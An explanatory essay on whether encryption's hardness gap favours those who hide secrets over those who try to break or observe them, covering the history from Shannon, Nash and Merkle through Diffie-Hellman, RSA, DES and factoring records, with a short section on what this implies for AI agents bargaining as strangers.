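# Computational hardness and whether it favours hiders over observers, from ciphers to AI agents

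## The argument that hiding outgrows breaking

Encryption turns a readable message into a scrambled one, the ciphertext, which only someone with a secret value called a key can easily turn back. Recovering the message without the key is usually possible in principle, but it takes a great deal of computation. The amount grows much faster than the computation needed to encrypt, since each bit added to the key makes encryption slightly more work but doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. Some programmers, cryptographers and activists have concluded from this that as computing power and intelligence grow, hiders will gain an ever larger advantage over observers. Whether they are right also matters for AI agents, which may one day have plans, intentions and capabilities to hide from one another.

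The argument involves three parties. The hider keeps a secret. The breaker tries to recover it from the ciphertext. The observer tries to learn it by any means, such as reading the ciphertext, watching what the hider does or stealing the hider's laptop. The hardness gap, or simply the gap, is the difference in growth rate between the hider's computation and the breaker's as the key gets longer.

### Keys, ciphers and security bits

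A bit is a 0 or a 1, and a key of n bits is one of 2^n possible strings. A cipher is a procedure for combining a key with a message. The most familiar modern cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) selected in 2000 after a public competition. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) describes a cipher that works on blocks of 128 bits, arranged in a four-by-four grid of bytes. Each round replaces every byte with another from a fixed table, shifts the rows, mixes the columns and combines the result with material derived from the key. One round skips one of these steps. AES uses 10 rounds for a 128-bit key, 12 for a 192-bit key and 14 for a 256-bit key.

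Going from AES-128 to AES-256 adds four rounds to the original ten, so the user does about 40% more work. The number of possible keys rises by a factor of 2^128, a number with 39 digits.

The number of keys matters because brute-force search is the one attack that works against any such cipher. The breaker tries keys one after another until one produces sensible text. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, compare it to dialling every combination on a safe. On average the right key turns up halfway through. The search can be split between machines, so twice the hardware finishes in half the time. But extra hardware helps very little against AES-128, because even a machine testing a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

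But key length alone is a poor measure of strength. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 2^88 possible keys, yet newspaper readers solve such puzzles by counting how often each letter occurs. Cryptographers therefore measure strength in security bits. A scheme has k security bits if the best known attack takes about 2^k steps, whatever the length of its key. LibreTexts' *What Qualifies as a Computationally Infeasible Attack* says that users can set security to any level they want by choosing the key length, but adds that attacks faster than brute force are sometimes unavoidable. The hider then needs a longer key for the same protection.

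How much further depends on how the work required by the best attack grows with n. Polynomial growth is growth like n^2 or n^3, and exponential growth is growth like 2^n. Subexponential growth, such as 2 raised to the square root of n, is faster than every fixed power of n but slower than 2^(cn) for every constant c above 0.

| n | Polynomial: n^2 | Subexponential: 2^√n | Exponential: 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
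| 100 | 10,000 | about 1,000 | about 10^30 |
| 400 | 160,000 | about 1 million | about 10^120 |
| 1,600 | 2.6 million | about 1 trillion | about 10^482 |

At n = 100 the subexponential amount of computation is smaller than the polynomial one, although it becomes far larger as n grows. This is why cryptographers separate asymptotic security, which concerns how the computation needed for an attack grows as keys lengthen without limit, from concrete security, which concerns how much computation an attack needs at the key size in use. AES has only three key sizes, so its figures are concrete. A claim about the distant future of hiding and breaking is asymptotic, so it needs a family of ciphers with one for every key length.

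### What a thousandfold budget buys

Suppose that encrypting with an n-bit key takes n^2 steps and breaking the encryption takes 2^n. At first, the hider can run 16,384 steps, just enough to use a 128-bit key, and the breaker can run 2^128 steps, just enough to break it. If both can then run a thousand times as many steps, the hider has about 16.4 million, enough to use a key of about 4,000 bits, since 4,000 is roughly the square root of 16.4 million. The breaker has 1,000 × 2^128 steps, enough to break a key of about 138 bits, since 1,000 is roughly 2^10.

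The hider can restore the old balance by moving from 128 bits to 138, far fewer than 4,000. This takes about 16% more work than before, and the hider can now do a thousand times as much.

The hider gains much less from extra computing power when the gap between the work of hiding and the work of breaking is smaller. Suppose breaking takes only the square of the number of steps that hiding takes, and both sides get a thousand times more computing power. A hider who uses all of it makes breaking take a million times more steps. The breaker can also do a thousand times more steps in the same time, so breaking takes a thousand times as long as before. A large organisation might make up that difference by buying more machines. If breaking instead takes a constant multiple of the work of hiding, say a million times as much, the extra computing power gives the hider no further advantage, because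 the work of breaking grows only as much as the breaker's computing power.

| Cost of breaking | Growth in the cost of breaking | Growth relative to the breaker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2^n, where hiding costs n^2 | about 2^3,920 | about 2^3,910 |
| 2^√n, where hiding costs n^2 | about 2^52 | about 2^42 |
| Square of the cost of hiding | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Constant multiple of the cost of hiding | 1,000 | 1 |

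Hiding outgrows breaking whenever the breaker's computational work rises more than proportionally with the hider's. The size of the gap between them determines whether the breaker can still realistically overcome the hider's advantage.

### The argument in its advocates' words

The idea was widely known among cryptography enthusiasts by the mid-1990s. Cassidy (1995), in *exponential relationship of crytographer and cryptanalyst*, asked about it on the cypherpunks mailing list, a forum for people who saw cryptography as a means of political change. He had been told that one extra bit doubles the work of a brute-force attack, and he wanted to know whether this was true and what complications it left out. He was writing a magazine article which argued that the nature of computing put the surveillance agencies in a losing position in the long run.

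A more ambitious version appeared on another list four years later. In *Re: quantum cryptanalysis*, bram (1999) proposed that "no matter what computing machine is available," the encrypter wins if both sides have the same machine. (He first typed "the cracker wins" and corrected himself within days.) His example was an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever halts, which no ordinary computer can do in general. A breaker with this device could crack any standard published cipher, but a hider could use the same device to design a new cipher that needed quadratically many queries to encrypt and exponentially many to crack. He admitted that he didn't "have any clue" how such a cipher would work, and he offered no proof of his theory.

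Motyka (1999), replying in the same thread, thought the theory "feels" correct but raised the first objection, that in a common real situation the cracker may have 10^5 or 10^6 times the encrypter's resources. This objection is weak if the gap is exponential, since a millionfold advantage is worth about 20 bits of key, but serious if the gap is quadratic, because the hider would have to use more than a million steps on each message before a breaker with a million times the budget fell short. Stewart (1999) drew a similar distinction in reply. He wrote that the encrypter "wins big" in systems with a cost ratio of 10^100 to 1, but he found ratios of 10^6 to 1 more interesting, because an agency facing one cannot tap everybody but can tap any one person it really wants.

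In October 1999 a subscriber asked the list whether quantum computers would help encrypters as much as they helped attackers. bram repeated his view that, given the same machine, the encrypter can always force the other side to do "vastly more" work, though he knew of no ciphers that used quantum computation in this way. An anonymous contributor (1999) wrote in *Re: Almost-Everywhere Superiority for Quantum Computing* that the known quantum algorithms speed up certain attacks and seem of little value for encryption. This is a problem for bram's theory as he stated it, because a new machine can evidently favour one side. The contributor still expected a 256-bit AES key to leave 128 bits of security against quantum search, so with ciphers of this kind the hider can offset the attacker's advantage by using a longer key. Public-key systems, in which anyone can encrypt but only the holder of a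 private key can decrypt, looked more vulnerable.

Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, also posted in that October thread, as a reply by Laurie (1999) shows. Thirteen years later he gave the argument its most quoted form in the introduction to *Cypherpunks* (2012), by Assange, Appelbaum and colleagues. "The universe believes in encryption," he wrote. "It is easier to encrypt information than it is to decrypt it." He compares this to the discovery that physics permits an atomic bomb. In his view, the universe did not have to be this way, but because it is, individuals can keep secrets from a superpower. He goes too far when he says that following people behind their ciphers would take infinite resources. Breaking a 256-bit key takes a finite, though hopelessly large, number of steps, and a shortcut could reduce it. He is right that "no amount of coercive force will ever solve a math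 problem", but force can make a person reveal a key. Assange almost certainly knew this, since the book lists among his programs Rubberhose, an encryption system that lets users deny that encrypted data exists.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, took the defender's advantage in cryptography as a starting point for designing blockchains in his 2016 essay *A Proof of Stake Design Philosophy*. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls for technologies that "shift the offense/defense balance toward defense" in biology, computer security and public debate as well as in cryptography, arguing that free and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy. His position is more cautious than Assange's because he holds that only some technologies favour the defender, so people have to choose and build those.

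### Four premises

The step from "one more bit doubles the breaker's work" to "hiders will outpace observers" depends on four further assumptions.

The argument depends on the problem actually being hard. Brute force gives only an upper limit on the work an attack takes, and Blaze and colleagues say there is no definitive way to examine a cipher and rule out a shortcut. They assume there is none in their calculations, but report that cryptographers regard this assumption as "rash". The mathematician John Nash conjectured in 1955 that the work needed to break nearly any sufficiently complex cipher grows exponentially, but nobody has yet proved that even one function is easy to compute and hard to invert in the sense cryptography needs. NIST has committed to re-examining AES every five years, or sooner if someone finds a mathematical weakness. Confidence also varies with the type of cipher.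 Schneier, in *Quantum Computing and Cryptography*, considers ciphers with a shared secret key easy to protect against quantum computers, but allows that public-key cryptography may turn out to be "a temporary anomaly".

The hider must also be able to choose a key long enough to withstand the breaker's future resources, because a breaker can record a ciphertext today and attack it decades later, when the hider can no longer lengthen the key. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a key needs about 14 extra bits to offset 20 years of progress. Blaze and colleagues therefore recommended 90 bits for secrets that had to last 20 years, against a minimum of 75 for protection at the time. By the same rule, a 128-bit key lasts about 80 years longer than a 75-bit key. Longer keys take little extra computation, but hiders are not always free to use them. US export policy in the mid-1990s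 generally limited mass-market software to 40-bit keys, and two students in Paris recovered one such key in a few days using idle time on their school's computers.

The secret must also be separable from everything else the hider shows. Credit card numbers meet this condition well, because nothing in a customer's public behaviour depends on the digits. An army's order to attack at dawn is harder to separate. The general staff can encrypt the order with a 256-bit key, but lorries and fuel still have to move the night before, and an observer on a hill can infer the attack from that movement without breaking the cipher, however long the key is.

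Finally, the argument requires that the observer can reach the secret only through the ciphertext. Even a secret that leaves no trace in the hider's conduct is stored somewhere in readable form, in a memory chip or a person's head, and the observer may be able to get it from there. Blaze and colleagues remark that nobody needs to break a window if the front door is unlocked. *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (Schneier, 2026) contrasts the mathematical imbalance in cryptography with computer security, where attack and defence are "much more balanced" and the advantage can shift overnight, so an observer who can choose between the two will attack the computer.

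### Why it matters for AI agents

Some conflicts happen because each side misjudges the other. Suppose two agents dispute a resource worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting over it, whoever wins. One believes it has a 70% chance of winning, so it expects 60 from a fight and will accept no less in a settlement. The other puts its chance at 60%, so it expects 50. Together they demand 110, but there is only 100 to divide, so they fight. Had both known that the odds were even, each would have expected 40 from a fight, and both would have preferred any division that gave each side more than 40.

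The argument from encryption suggests that such mistakes would not become rarer as agents grow more capable. If the gap between hiding and breaking protects what agents know about themselves, two agents that both become a thousand times more capable may be as opaque to each other as before, or more so. Their demands would still add up to 110 unless each side chose to disclose its position and could get the other to believe it. If more capable agents could instead read one another's strength and intentions, such mistakes should become rarer, and a world of very capable AI systems might be more peaceful for that reason alone.

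## 1949 to 1978: ciphers that cost far more to break than to use

The first mathematical theory of secrecy included a cipher that no amount of computation can break, whereas the argument that hiders outpace observers is about how much computation each side needs. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, developed the theory during the Second World War. Diffie (2015) traces it to a confidential report that Shannon wrote in 1945. Shannon published a public version as *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949).

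### Perfect secrecy

Shannon called a cipher perfectly secret if seeing the ciphertext gives the breaker no reason to change any belief about the message. In symbols, P(M | E) = P(M) for every message M and every ciphertext E, where P(M) is the probability the breaker assigns to M before seeing E, and P(M | E) is the probability afterwards.

Suppose a general will send either 1 for "attack" or 0 for "wait", and the breaker thinks an attack is 70% likely. The general and the recipient share a secret key, 0 or 1, chosen by a coin toss. If the key is 0, the general sends the message unchanged, and if the key is 1, the general flips it. The breaker intercepts a 1. It could be an attack order sent with key 0, with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, or a wait order sent with key 1, with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The breaker therefore still thinks an attack is 70% likely, since 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15)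 = 0.7.

The one-time pad encrypts each bit of a longer message in this way, using a fresh random key bit every time. To send 1011 with the key 0110, the sender flips the two middle bits and transmits 1101. A breaker with unlimited computing power can try all 16 possible keys, but will only get all 16 four-bit messages, with no way to tell which is right. The wrong keys produce every other sensible message of the same length, whereas with an ordinary cipher they almost always produce gibberish.

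If a ciphertext is to rule out no possible message, the key must be at least as long as the message. Every possible message needs a key that turns the ciphertext into it, and each key turns the ciphertext into only one message, so there must be at least as many keys as messages. There are 2^N possible N-bit messages, so the key needs at least N bits. A 128-bit key is too short for a million-bit message. It allows at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 possible messages, and a breaker with unlimited computing power could list them and pick the one that makes sense.

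The users also have to deliver all this key material in advance and never use any of it twice. If they encrypt two messages with the same pad, a breaker can combine the ciphertexts so that the pad cancels out, leaving a mixture of the two messages that can often be solved. *The Cost of Cryptography* (Dodis, 2013) describes how Soviet senders made this mistake, which allowed American codebreakers in the VENONA project to read about 3,000 messages in whole or in part.

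### Secrecy that rests on work

Most users want a short key that they can use many times, so they have to give up perfect secrecy. Shannon showed how quickly secrecy is lost as the ciphertext gets longer. With the letter-swapping cipher used in newspaper puzzles, an eight-letter ciphertext has a great many possible readings in English. At 15 letters there are generally still several, but beyond about 50 there is nearly always only one, and the message is then protected only by the work of finding it.

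Shannon proposed measuring this protection by the average work, in hours of labour for example, needed to find the key from a given amount of ciphertext. A cipher is good in practice if breaking it takes more work than the enemy can do, or takes so long that the answer is no longer useful. He compared the contest to a game with two moves, in which the designer chooses a cipher and the cryptanalyst, knowing the choice, picks the best method of attack. The designer therefore has to make every attack require a lot of work, including attacks that nobody knows yet.

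The letter-swapping cipher has roughly 2^88 keys, but a breaker who could rule out half of the remaining keys with each test would need only 88 tests. Cryptanalysts can do something like this by guessing a single letter, checking the guess against the rest of the text and moving on to the next. Shannon called this piece-by-piece solution the crucial weakness of most ciphers. He proposed making each small part of the ciphertext depend on a large part of the key, so that a breaker cannot tell when a guess is partly correct.

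He also saw two ways to gain confidence in a cipher. A designer could study every general method of attack and make the cipher resist them all, or build the cipher so that breaking it would also mean solving a problem already known to be laborious. Public-key cryptography later used the second approach.

### Nash's letter to the NSA

Shannon measured how the work of breaking a particular cipher changes as the breaker collects more ciphertext. John Nash, an assistant professor at MIT already known for game theory, asked how that work grows as the key gets longer, and the argument about hiders and observers depends on the answer.

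In 1955, John Nash wrote letters, transcribed in *John Nash on cryptography*, to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government. He considers a cipher with a key of r bits and assumes that the enemy knows everything about it except the key. He says that about r bits of ciphertext more or less determine the key, but that the cipher can still be secure in practice if finding the key takes a long enough computation.

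Nash therefore proposed classifying ciphers by how the length of this computation increases with r. For the strongest ciphers it grows exponentially, because the enemy can do no better than try all 2^r keys. For the weakest, such as letter-swapping ciphers, it grows only as a small power of r, like r^2 or r^3, because the enemy can find the key one piece at a time.

Nash then conjectured that for almost all sufficiently complex ciphers, especially those in which different parts of the key interact in complicated ways, the average length of the key-finding computation grows exponentially with the length of the key. If this was true, designers could make effectively unbreakable ciphers, and codebreaking by skilled teams "should become a thing of the past". Nash said that he could not prove the conjecture, even for one special type of cipher, and did not expect anyone else to. He still thought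 that the government should act on it if experts found it plausible, keep the principle secret and watch for foreign countries moving towards unbreakable ciphers.

Nash also sent a design for a cipher machine that he believed had this property. It stored a row of bits and at each step rearranged them in one of two fixed ways, depending on the latest bit of ciphertext. The key was the choice of the two rearrangements. In March 1955 the NSA replied, without giving details, that the principles were "ingenious" but did not meet its security requirements. Internally, the agency wrote that the system "affords only limited security" and needed a comparatively large amount of equipment.

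The NSA seems to have been right about the machine. *John Nash on cryptography* reprints a 2012 judgement by the computer scientist David Johnson that modern researchers found it easy to break, and a comment from a self-described non-expert who says he broke it in about an hour. This counts against the conjecture as Nash worded it, since his own complicated cipher did not have the exponential strength he expected. Computational Complexity's *Nash and the NSA* (2012) rejects the conjecture because Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, was complex too, and the NSA knew how to break it. The post also points out that proving the conjecture for even one cipher would settle the most famous open question in computer science, whether some problems are hard to solve although their solutions are easy to check.

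Cryptographers today rely on a more modest but equally unproven claim, that some carefully chosen ciphers are exponentially hard to break. Nash was at least partly right about the decline of codebreaking. Dodis wrote in 2013 that, with long enough keys, none of the major ciphers in use appeared to have a mathematical weakness that attackers could exploit in practice. The largest surveillance programmes instead collected messages before encryption or after decryption. Nash's letters stayed classified until 2012, and LibreTexts' *Basing Cryptography on Limits of Computation* suggests that the agency might have hastened modern cryptography by releasing them earlier.

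### Merkle's puzzles

Shannon and Nash assumed that the users already shared a key, which someone, perhaps a trusted courier, had to carry between them. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, wondered whether this was necessary. *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels (1974)* (Merkle, 2002) contains his early drafts and an interview about them. He imagined that an enemy had learned everything stored in a computer and in the terminal connected to it, and that the leak had just been sealed, but that the enemy could still read every message between the two machines. He tried to prove that they could never communicate privately again, and when he failed, he began looking for a way they could.

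Merkle's course instructor rejected the idea, and Merkle dropped the course. A referee for a leading computing journal then called his paper "not in the mainstream of present cryptography thinking". The journal did not publish it until 1978.

*Secure Communications Over Insecure Channels* (Merkle, 1978) describes how Alice and Bob can agree on a key while an observer reads everything they send. The method uses puzzles, which are messages encrypted with keys short enough to find by brute force.

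1. Alice makes N puzzles. Each contains a random identification number, a long random key and a fixed marker that everyone knows. She encrypts each puzzle with a short key chosen from about N possibilities, and sends them all to Bob.
2. Bob picks one puzzle at random and tries the short keys until the marker appears. He now has an identification number and a long key.
3. Bob sends the identification number back, unencrypted. Alice looks it up in her records and finds the same long key, which the two of them then use to encrypt their conversation.

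Alice takes about N steps to make the puzzles, and Bob takes about N steps to solve one. The observer sees the identification number but cannot tell which puzzle it came from, so he has to solve puzzles until he finds the right one. On average he solves N/2 puzzles at about N steps each, for a total of about N^2/2 steps.

If every machine does a million steps a second and N is a million, Alice and Bob each work for about a second and the observer for nearly six days. If N is a billion, they each work for about 17 minutes and the observer for roughly 16,000 years. But an observer with a million such machines would need only half a second when N is a million and six days when N is a billion. Alice would also have to transmit a billion puzzles in the larger case to start one conversation. Merkle acknowledged that realistic security would need a large and costly N. He conjectured that a method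 could make the observer's work exponentially greater than the users', and by the time his paper appeared he and Martin Hellman had proposed one, the knapsack system, which other cryptographers soon broke.

### Why the puzzles stop at a square

*Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal* (Barak and Mahmoody, 2008) proves that nobody can improve much on Merkle's gap using only the kind of scrambling he relied on. The proof treats the scrambler as an idealised random function, which is like a public machine that gives a random answer to every new input and repeats that answer if anyone enters the same input again. The function has no internal pattern to exploit, so nobody can predict an answer without entering the input.

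Alice and Bob can use the machine to share a secret because they may both have entered the same input without openly stating it. The attacks find these shared inputs. In an earlier attack, by Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich in 1989, the eavesdropper repeatedly simulates versions of Alice and Bob that fit everything she has seen so far, then enters every input the simulated pair would have entered. If Alice and Bob each make n queries, she needs on the order of n^6. Barak and Mahmoody reduce this to the order of n^2 by making better use of what the messages reveal about Alice and Bob's inputs. Merkle's method already forces an eavesdropper to make about that many queries, so neither side can do substantially better.

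Before this result, a method that took 10^9 queries to use might have taken 10^54 to break. The new limit is about 10^18, ignoring constant factors. A thousand machines each making a billion queries a second would make that many in less than two weeks.

The theorem counts only queries to the random function and sets no limit on the eavesdropper's other computation, so it doesn't rule out a larger than quadratic gap in real methods of agreeing on a key. It does show that a perfect scrambler cannot by itself give strangers such a gap, however many messages they exchange. For that they need a problem with mathematical structure that they can exploit and, they hope, an eavesdropper can't. Barak and Mahmoody warn that the same structure might one day make an unforeseen attack possible. They see a possible use for Merkle's method if that happens, because its quadratic advantage becomes more useful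 as computers get faster. Quantum computers are an exception, since a quantum search would break Merkle's own method in about as many queries as it takes to use it.

### Diffie-Hellman key exchange

Arithmetic with remainders provided the structure that made a larger gap possible. In *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), Diffie and Hellman set out to remove the need to send keys ahead by courier or registered mail. Their method starts from two public numbers, a prime p and a base g. With p = 23 and g = 5, every result is the remainder after division by 23, written "mod 23".

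| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a secret exponent | 6 | 15 |
| Computes and sends | 5^6 mod 23 = 8 | 5^15 mod 23 = 19 |
| Raises the number received to the secret exponent | 19^6 mod 23 = 2 | 8^15 mod 23 = 2 |

Alice and Bob both arrive at 2. Alice computed (5^15)^6 and Bob computed (5^6)^15, which both equal 5^90, and 5^90 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. The observer has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, but not the 2 or either exponent.

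Alice and Bob can compute high powers quickly, even with enormous numbers, by repeated squaring. Squaring 5 gives 25, which leaves 2 when divided by 23. Squaring again gives 4, so 5^4 leaves 4, and 5^6 leaves 4 × 2 = 8. An exponent of n bits takes at most about 2n multiplications. The observer has to find which power of 5 leaves 8, a problem called the discrete logarithm. He can try all 22 exponents when p = 23, but a large prime allows too many to try. Near misses give him little help, since the remainders follow no obvious pattern as the exponent rises. Nobody knows a general way to find the shared number that is much easier than solving this problem.

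In 1976 the best published method for finding a discrete logarithm modulo a prime p took about √p steps. For a 200-bit prime that is around 2^100, or 10^30, while Alice and Bob would need at most about 800 multiplications each. As far as anyone outside the secret agencies knew, the gap between the work of using the system and the work of breaking it was exponential. Mathematicians later found a subexponential method, which narrowed the gap, but it was still far larger than the one in Merkle's puzzles.

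### RSA

In Diffie-Hellman, both sides have to contribute a number before they share a key. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a way for one person to publish a key that anyone could use to send them a secret. The central point of their paper, *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, is that publishing the encryption key does not reveal the decryption key.

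A toy example shows how their system, known as RSA, works. Bob picks two primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get the modulus, 33. He also multiplies (3 − 1) by (11 − 1) to get 20. He then chooses two exponents, such as 3 and 7, whose product is one more than a multiple of 20. He publishes the modulus and the exponent 3, and keeps the exponent 7 and the two primes secret.

To send Bob the number 4, Alice computes 4^3 = 64, divides it by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Bob computes 31^7 mod 33 and gets 4 back. Together the two steps raise the message to the power 21, and the 21st power of any number leaves the same remainder as the number itself when divided by 33.

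An observer who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the 20, then the 7, and read everything. RSA's security therefore depends on the difficulty of factoring, which here means recovering two primes from their product. A computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits in a fraction of a second, but no known method lets an ordinary computer reverse this in a reasonable time. The primes must be larger now than in 1977, when the inventors set a 129-digit modulus as a public challenge.

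Bob can also use his keys in the opposite order to sign a message. To sign the number 4, he computes 4^7 mod 33 = 16 and publishes both numbers. Anyone can check that 16^3 mod 33 = 4, but only someone who knows the 7 can easily produce the 16. Strangers can therefore recognise each other at a second meeting by checking that the same key holder has signed again.

Dodis estimates that public-key encryption takes perhaps 100 times as long as shared-key encryption for short messages. People therefore use it to send a short random key and then encrypt the rest of the conversation with a fast cipher such as AES.

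Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had discovered the basic technique in 1973, before the system's inventors did, but it remained secret until 1997, according to DI Management's *RSA Algorithm*. An agency could keep an attack secret for just as long, so the best attack known to the public may not be the best known to anyone.

### What strangers can now hide

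Before public-key methods, two parties who wanted to share a secret generally had to share an earlier one, delivered by a route the observer could not watch. Diffie-Hellman and RSA removed this requirement. Two parties who have never met can now agree on a key even if an observer records every message and knows exactly how the method works. This is the case closest to AI agents that meet as strangers. Two agents built by different companies may have no shared history or private channel, and a third party may control the network that carries all their messages.

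The agents need randomness that the observer cannot predict. Merkle saw early on that if both machines are deterministic, someone who knows their starting state and reads their messages can work out everything they do. An observer with a complete copy of an agent could run the copy on the same messages and obtain the same secret exponent without solving any hard problem. The agent can prevent this by drawing its exponent from a physical source of randomness that the copy does not share.

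An observer who can alter messages as well as read them is a more serious problem, because he can carry out one Diffie-Hellman exchange with Alice while posing as Bob, and another with Bob while posing as Alice. He can then decrypt each message, read it and re-encrypt it for the other. Merkle recognised that the parties must be able to detect tampering, and suggested a public directory of everyone's first messages, which need not be secret but must be correct. Today companies called certificate authorities do a similar job by signing statements about which key belongs to whom. In 2011 someone obtained a false certificate for Google from a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, and used it to intercept the traffic of Google users in Iran without having to factor any large numbers.

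Even when all this goes well, the shared key protects the two agents' conversation from third parties but doesn't protect the agents from each other. If one claims that it would win a fight, the other can be confident that no outsider has read the claim but still has to decide whether to believe it.

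## Since 1977: faster computers, better algorithms and quantum machines

Nash and the inventors of RSA could only guess how fast the work of breaking a cipher would grow with the length of its key, because nobody could prove that no better attack existed. Almost fifty years of attempts have since shown how good their guesses were. Codebreakers have gained from faster machines, which a slightly longer key can offset, and from better methods, which are harder to prepare for because they can change how fast the work grows with key length.

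### RSA-129

In August 1977 Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column published a challenge from the inventors of RSA. They offered $100 for decrypting a message encrypted with a 129-digit modulus, now known as RSA-129. Rivest estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. In April 1994 Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the two factors, which revealed the message "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage". Some 600 volunteers had lent them about 1,600 machines over the internet for eight months.

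The job took about 5,000 MIPS-years, the work a computer running a million instructions a second would do in 5,000 years. A good minicomputer of 1977 ran at about that speed. The method used in 1994 would therefore have taken 5,000 years on one such machine, rather than 40 quadrillion, so better methods account for a factor of about 8 trillion. Using many faster machines cut the 5,000 years to eight months, a factor of about 7,500. If Rivest's estimate assumed a faster computer, better methods account for an even larger factor.

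Some of that improvement was already available in 1977. The inventors' own paper gives a formula for the number of steps needed to factor a number by Richard Schroeppel's method. For a number the size of RSA-129, the formula gives about 6 × 10^17 steps, or roughly 20,000 years at a million steps a second, so the famous estimate was far too high even by the inventors' own paper. In the same paper, the inventors recommended a 200-digit modulus for real use, and a German team factored a 200-digit challenge number in 2005.

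The fast methods look for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the number being factored. To factor 1,649, for example, a breaker can start with 41^2, which leaves 32 when divided by 1,649, and 43^2, which leaves 200. Neither 32 nor 200 is a square, but their product is 6,400, which is 80^2. So (41 × 43)^2 and 80^2 leave the same remainder. Since 41 × 43 leaves 114, 1,649 must divide 114^2 − 80^2, which equals 34 × 194. The factor 34 shares 17 with 1,649 and the factor 194 shares 97, so 1,649 = 17 × 97.

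Results like 32 and 200 are useless alone, but a breaker can collect millions of them and combine them at the end, which is why 600 volunteers could help. This method is a form of the piece-by-piece solution that Shannon considered the main weakness of ciphers, and it works because whole numbers break up into primes.

### DES

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM and the NSA developed in the 1970s, was broken for a different reason: its 56-bit key was too short. Blaze and colleagues calculated in 1996 that $300,000 of custom chips would find a DES key in three hours on average. They say many people recognised from the start that the key would be too short before the end of the century.

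In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine it had built for less than $250,000. The machine's roughly 1,800 custom chips together tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that rate a search takes four and a half days on average, which is much slower than the 1996 calculation but fast enough to make DES insecure.

The Foundation simply tried keys, and better methods played almost no part in this. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, and then Mitsuru Matsui, had published attacks in the early 1990s that take fewer steps than trying every key. But Matsui's attack needs about 2^43 blocks of text, all encrypted with one key, for which the breaker knows both the message and the ciphertext. That is around 70 terabytes, far more than any ordinary user of the time would have sent.

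Users could respond by encrypting three times with separate keys, a method known as triple DES. Encryption then takes three times the work, while the best practical attack takes about 2^112 steps instead of 2^56. At the speed of the Foundation's machine, 2^112 trials would take nearly two quadrillion years.

### The number field sieve

Protection costs RSA users more, because the best attack on RSA is subexponential. It is called the number field sieve, and mathematicians developed it around 1990 from the trick with two squares. Its running time for a modulus N is written L_N[1/3, 1.923], which stands for

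e^((1.923 + o(1)) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and o(1) is an error term that shrinks towards zero as N grows. The 1/3 matters most. If it were 1, the running time would be exponential in the length of N, and if it were 0 it would be polynomial. The method that factored RSA-129 has 1/2 in that place, so the number field sieve lowered the growth rate as well as the cost.

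With the error term dropped, the formula gives about 2^117 steps for a 2,048-bit modulus (RSA-2048) and about 2^156 for a 4,096-bit one. Each decryption with the longer modulus takes the key's owner about eight times as much work, because multiplying numbers twice as long takes about four times the work and there are twice as many multiplications.

| Change | Extra work for the user | Extra work for the best practical attack on an ordinary computer |
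|---|---|---|
| DES to triple DES | 3 times | about 2^56 times |
| AES-128 to AES-256 | 1.4 times | about 2^128 times |
| RSA-2048 to RSA-4096 | 8 times | about 2^39 times |

A factor of 2^39 is more than 500 billion, so lengthening an RSA key still adds far more work for the breaker than for the owner. In February 2020, French and American researchers set a factoring record with RSA-250, a number of 250 digits, or 829 bits. This took about 2,700 core-years, the equivalent of one processor core running for 2,700 years. By the formula, factoring RSA-2048 would take more than 200 billion times as much computation.

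Schneier (2013), in *The Cryptopocalypse*, gives four reasons why factoring keeps getting easier. Computers get faster and better connected, which is fairly predictable. People also improve the existing algorithms, though irregularly, and occasionally someone makes a fundamental advance in mathematics. He worried only about the last, and thought it had been "trivially easy" to stay ahead of the other three by lengthening keys. So far he has been right about new messages attacked with ordinary computers.

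### Stored ciphertext

Longer keys protect only new messages. A ciphertext that someone has already copied keeps its original key, which must withstand every later machine and method. By 1994 the inventors of RSA could use much longer keys, but these could not protect the message that a magazine had printed in 1977.

Blaze and colleagues recommended extra key bits for long-lived secrets to allow for steady growth in computing power, but no one knows how many to add for a future mathematical discovery.

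Intelligence agencies can store encrypted traffic cheaply until they can decrypt it, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 names this as a present risk to the United States (reprinted in Embedded Computing Design's *President Trump Announces Executive Order 14412*, 2026). Signatures are less exposed, because a forger has to produce a false signature while people still accept that kind of key.

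### Shor's algorithm

The largest mathematical advance came in 1994, the year RSA-129 was factored, when Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, found a way for a quantum computer to factor numbers in polynomial time. The method needs a larger quantum computer than anyone has yet built. A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures them.

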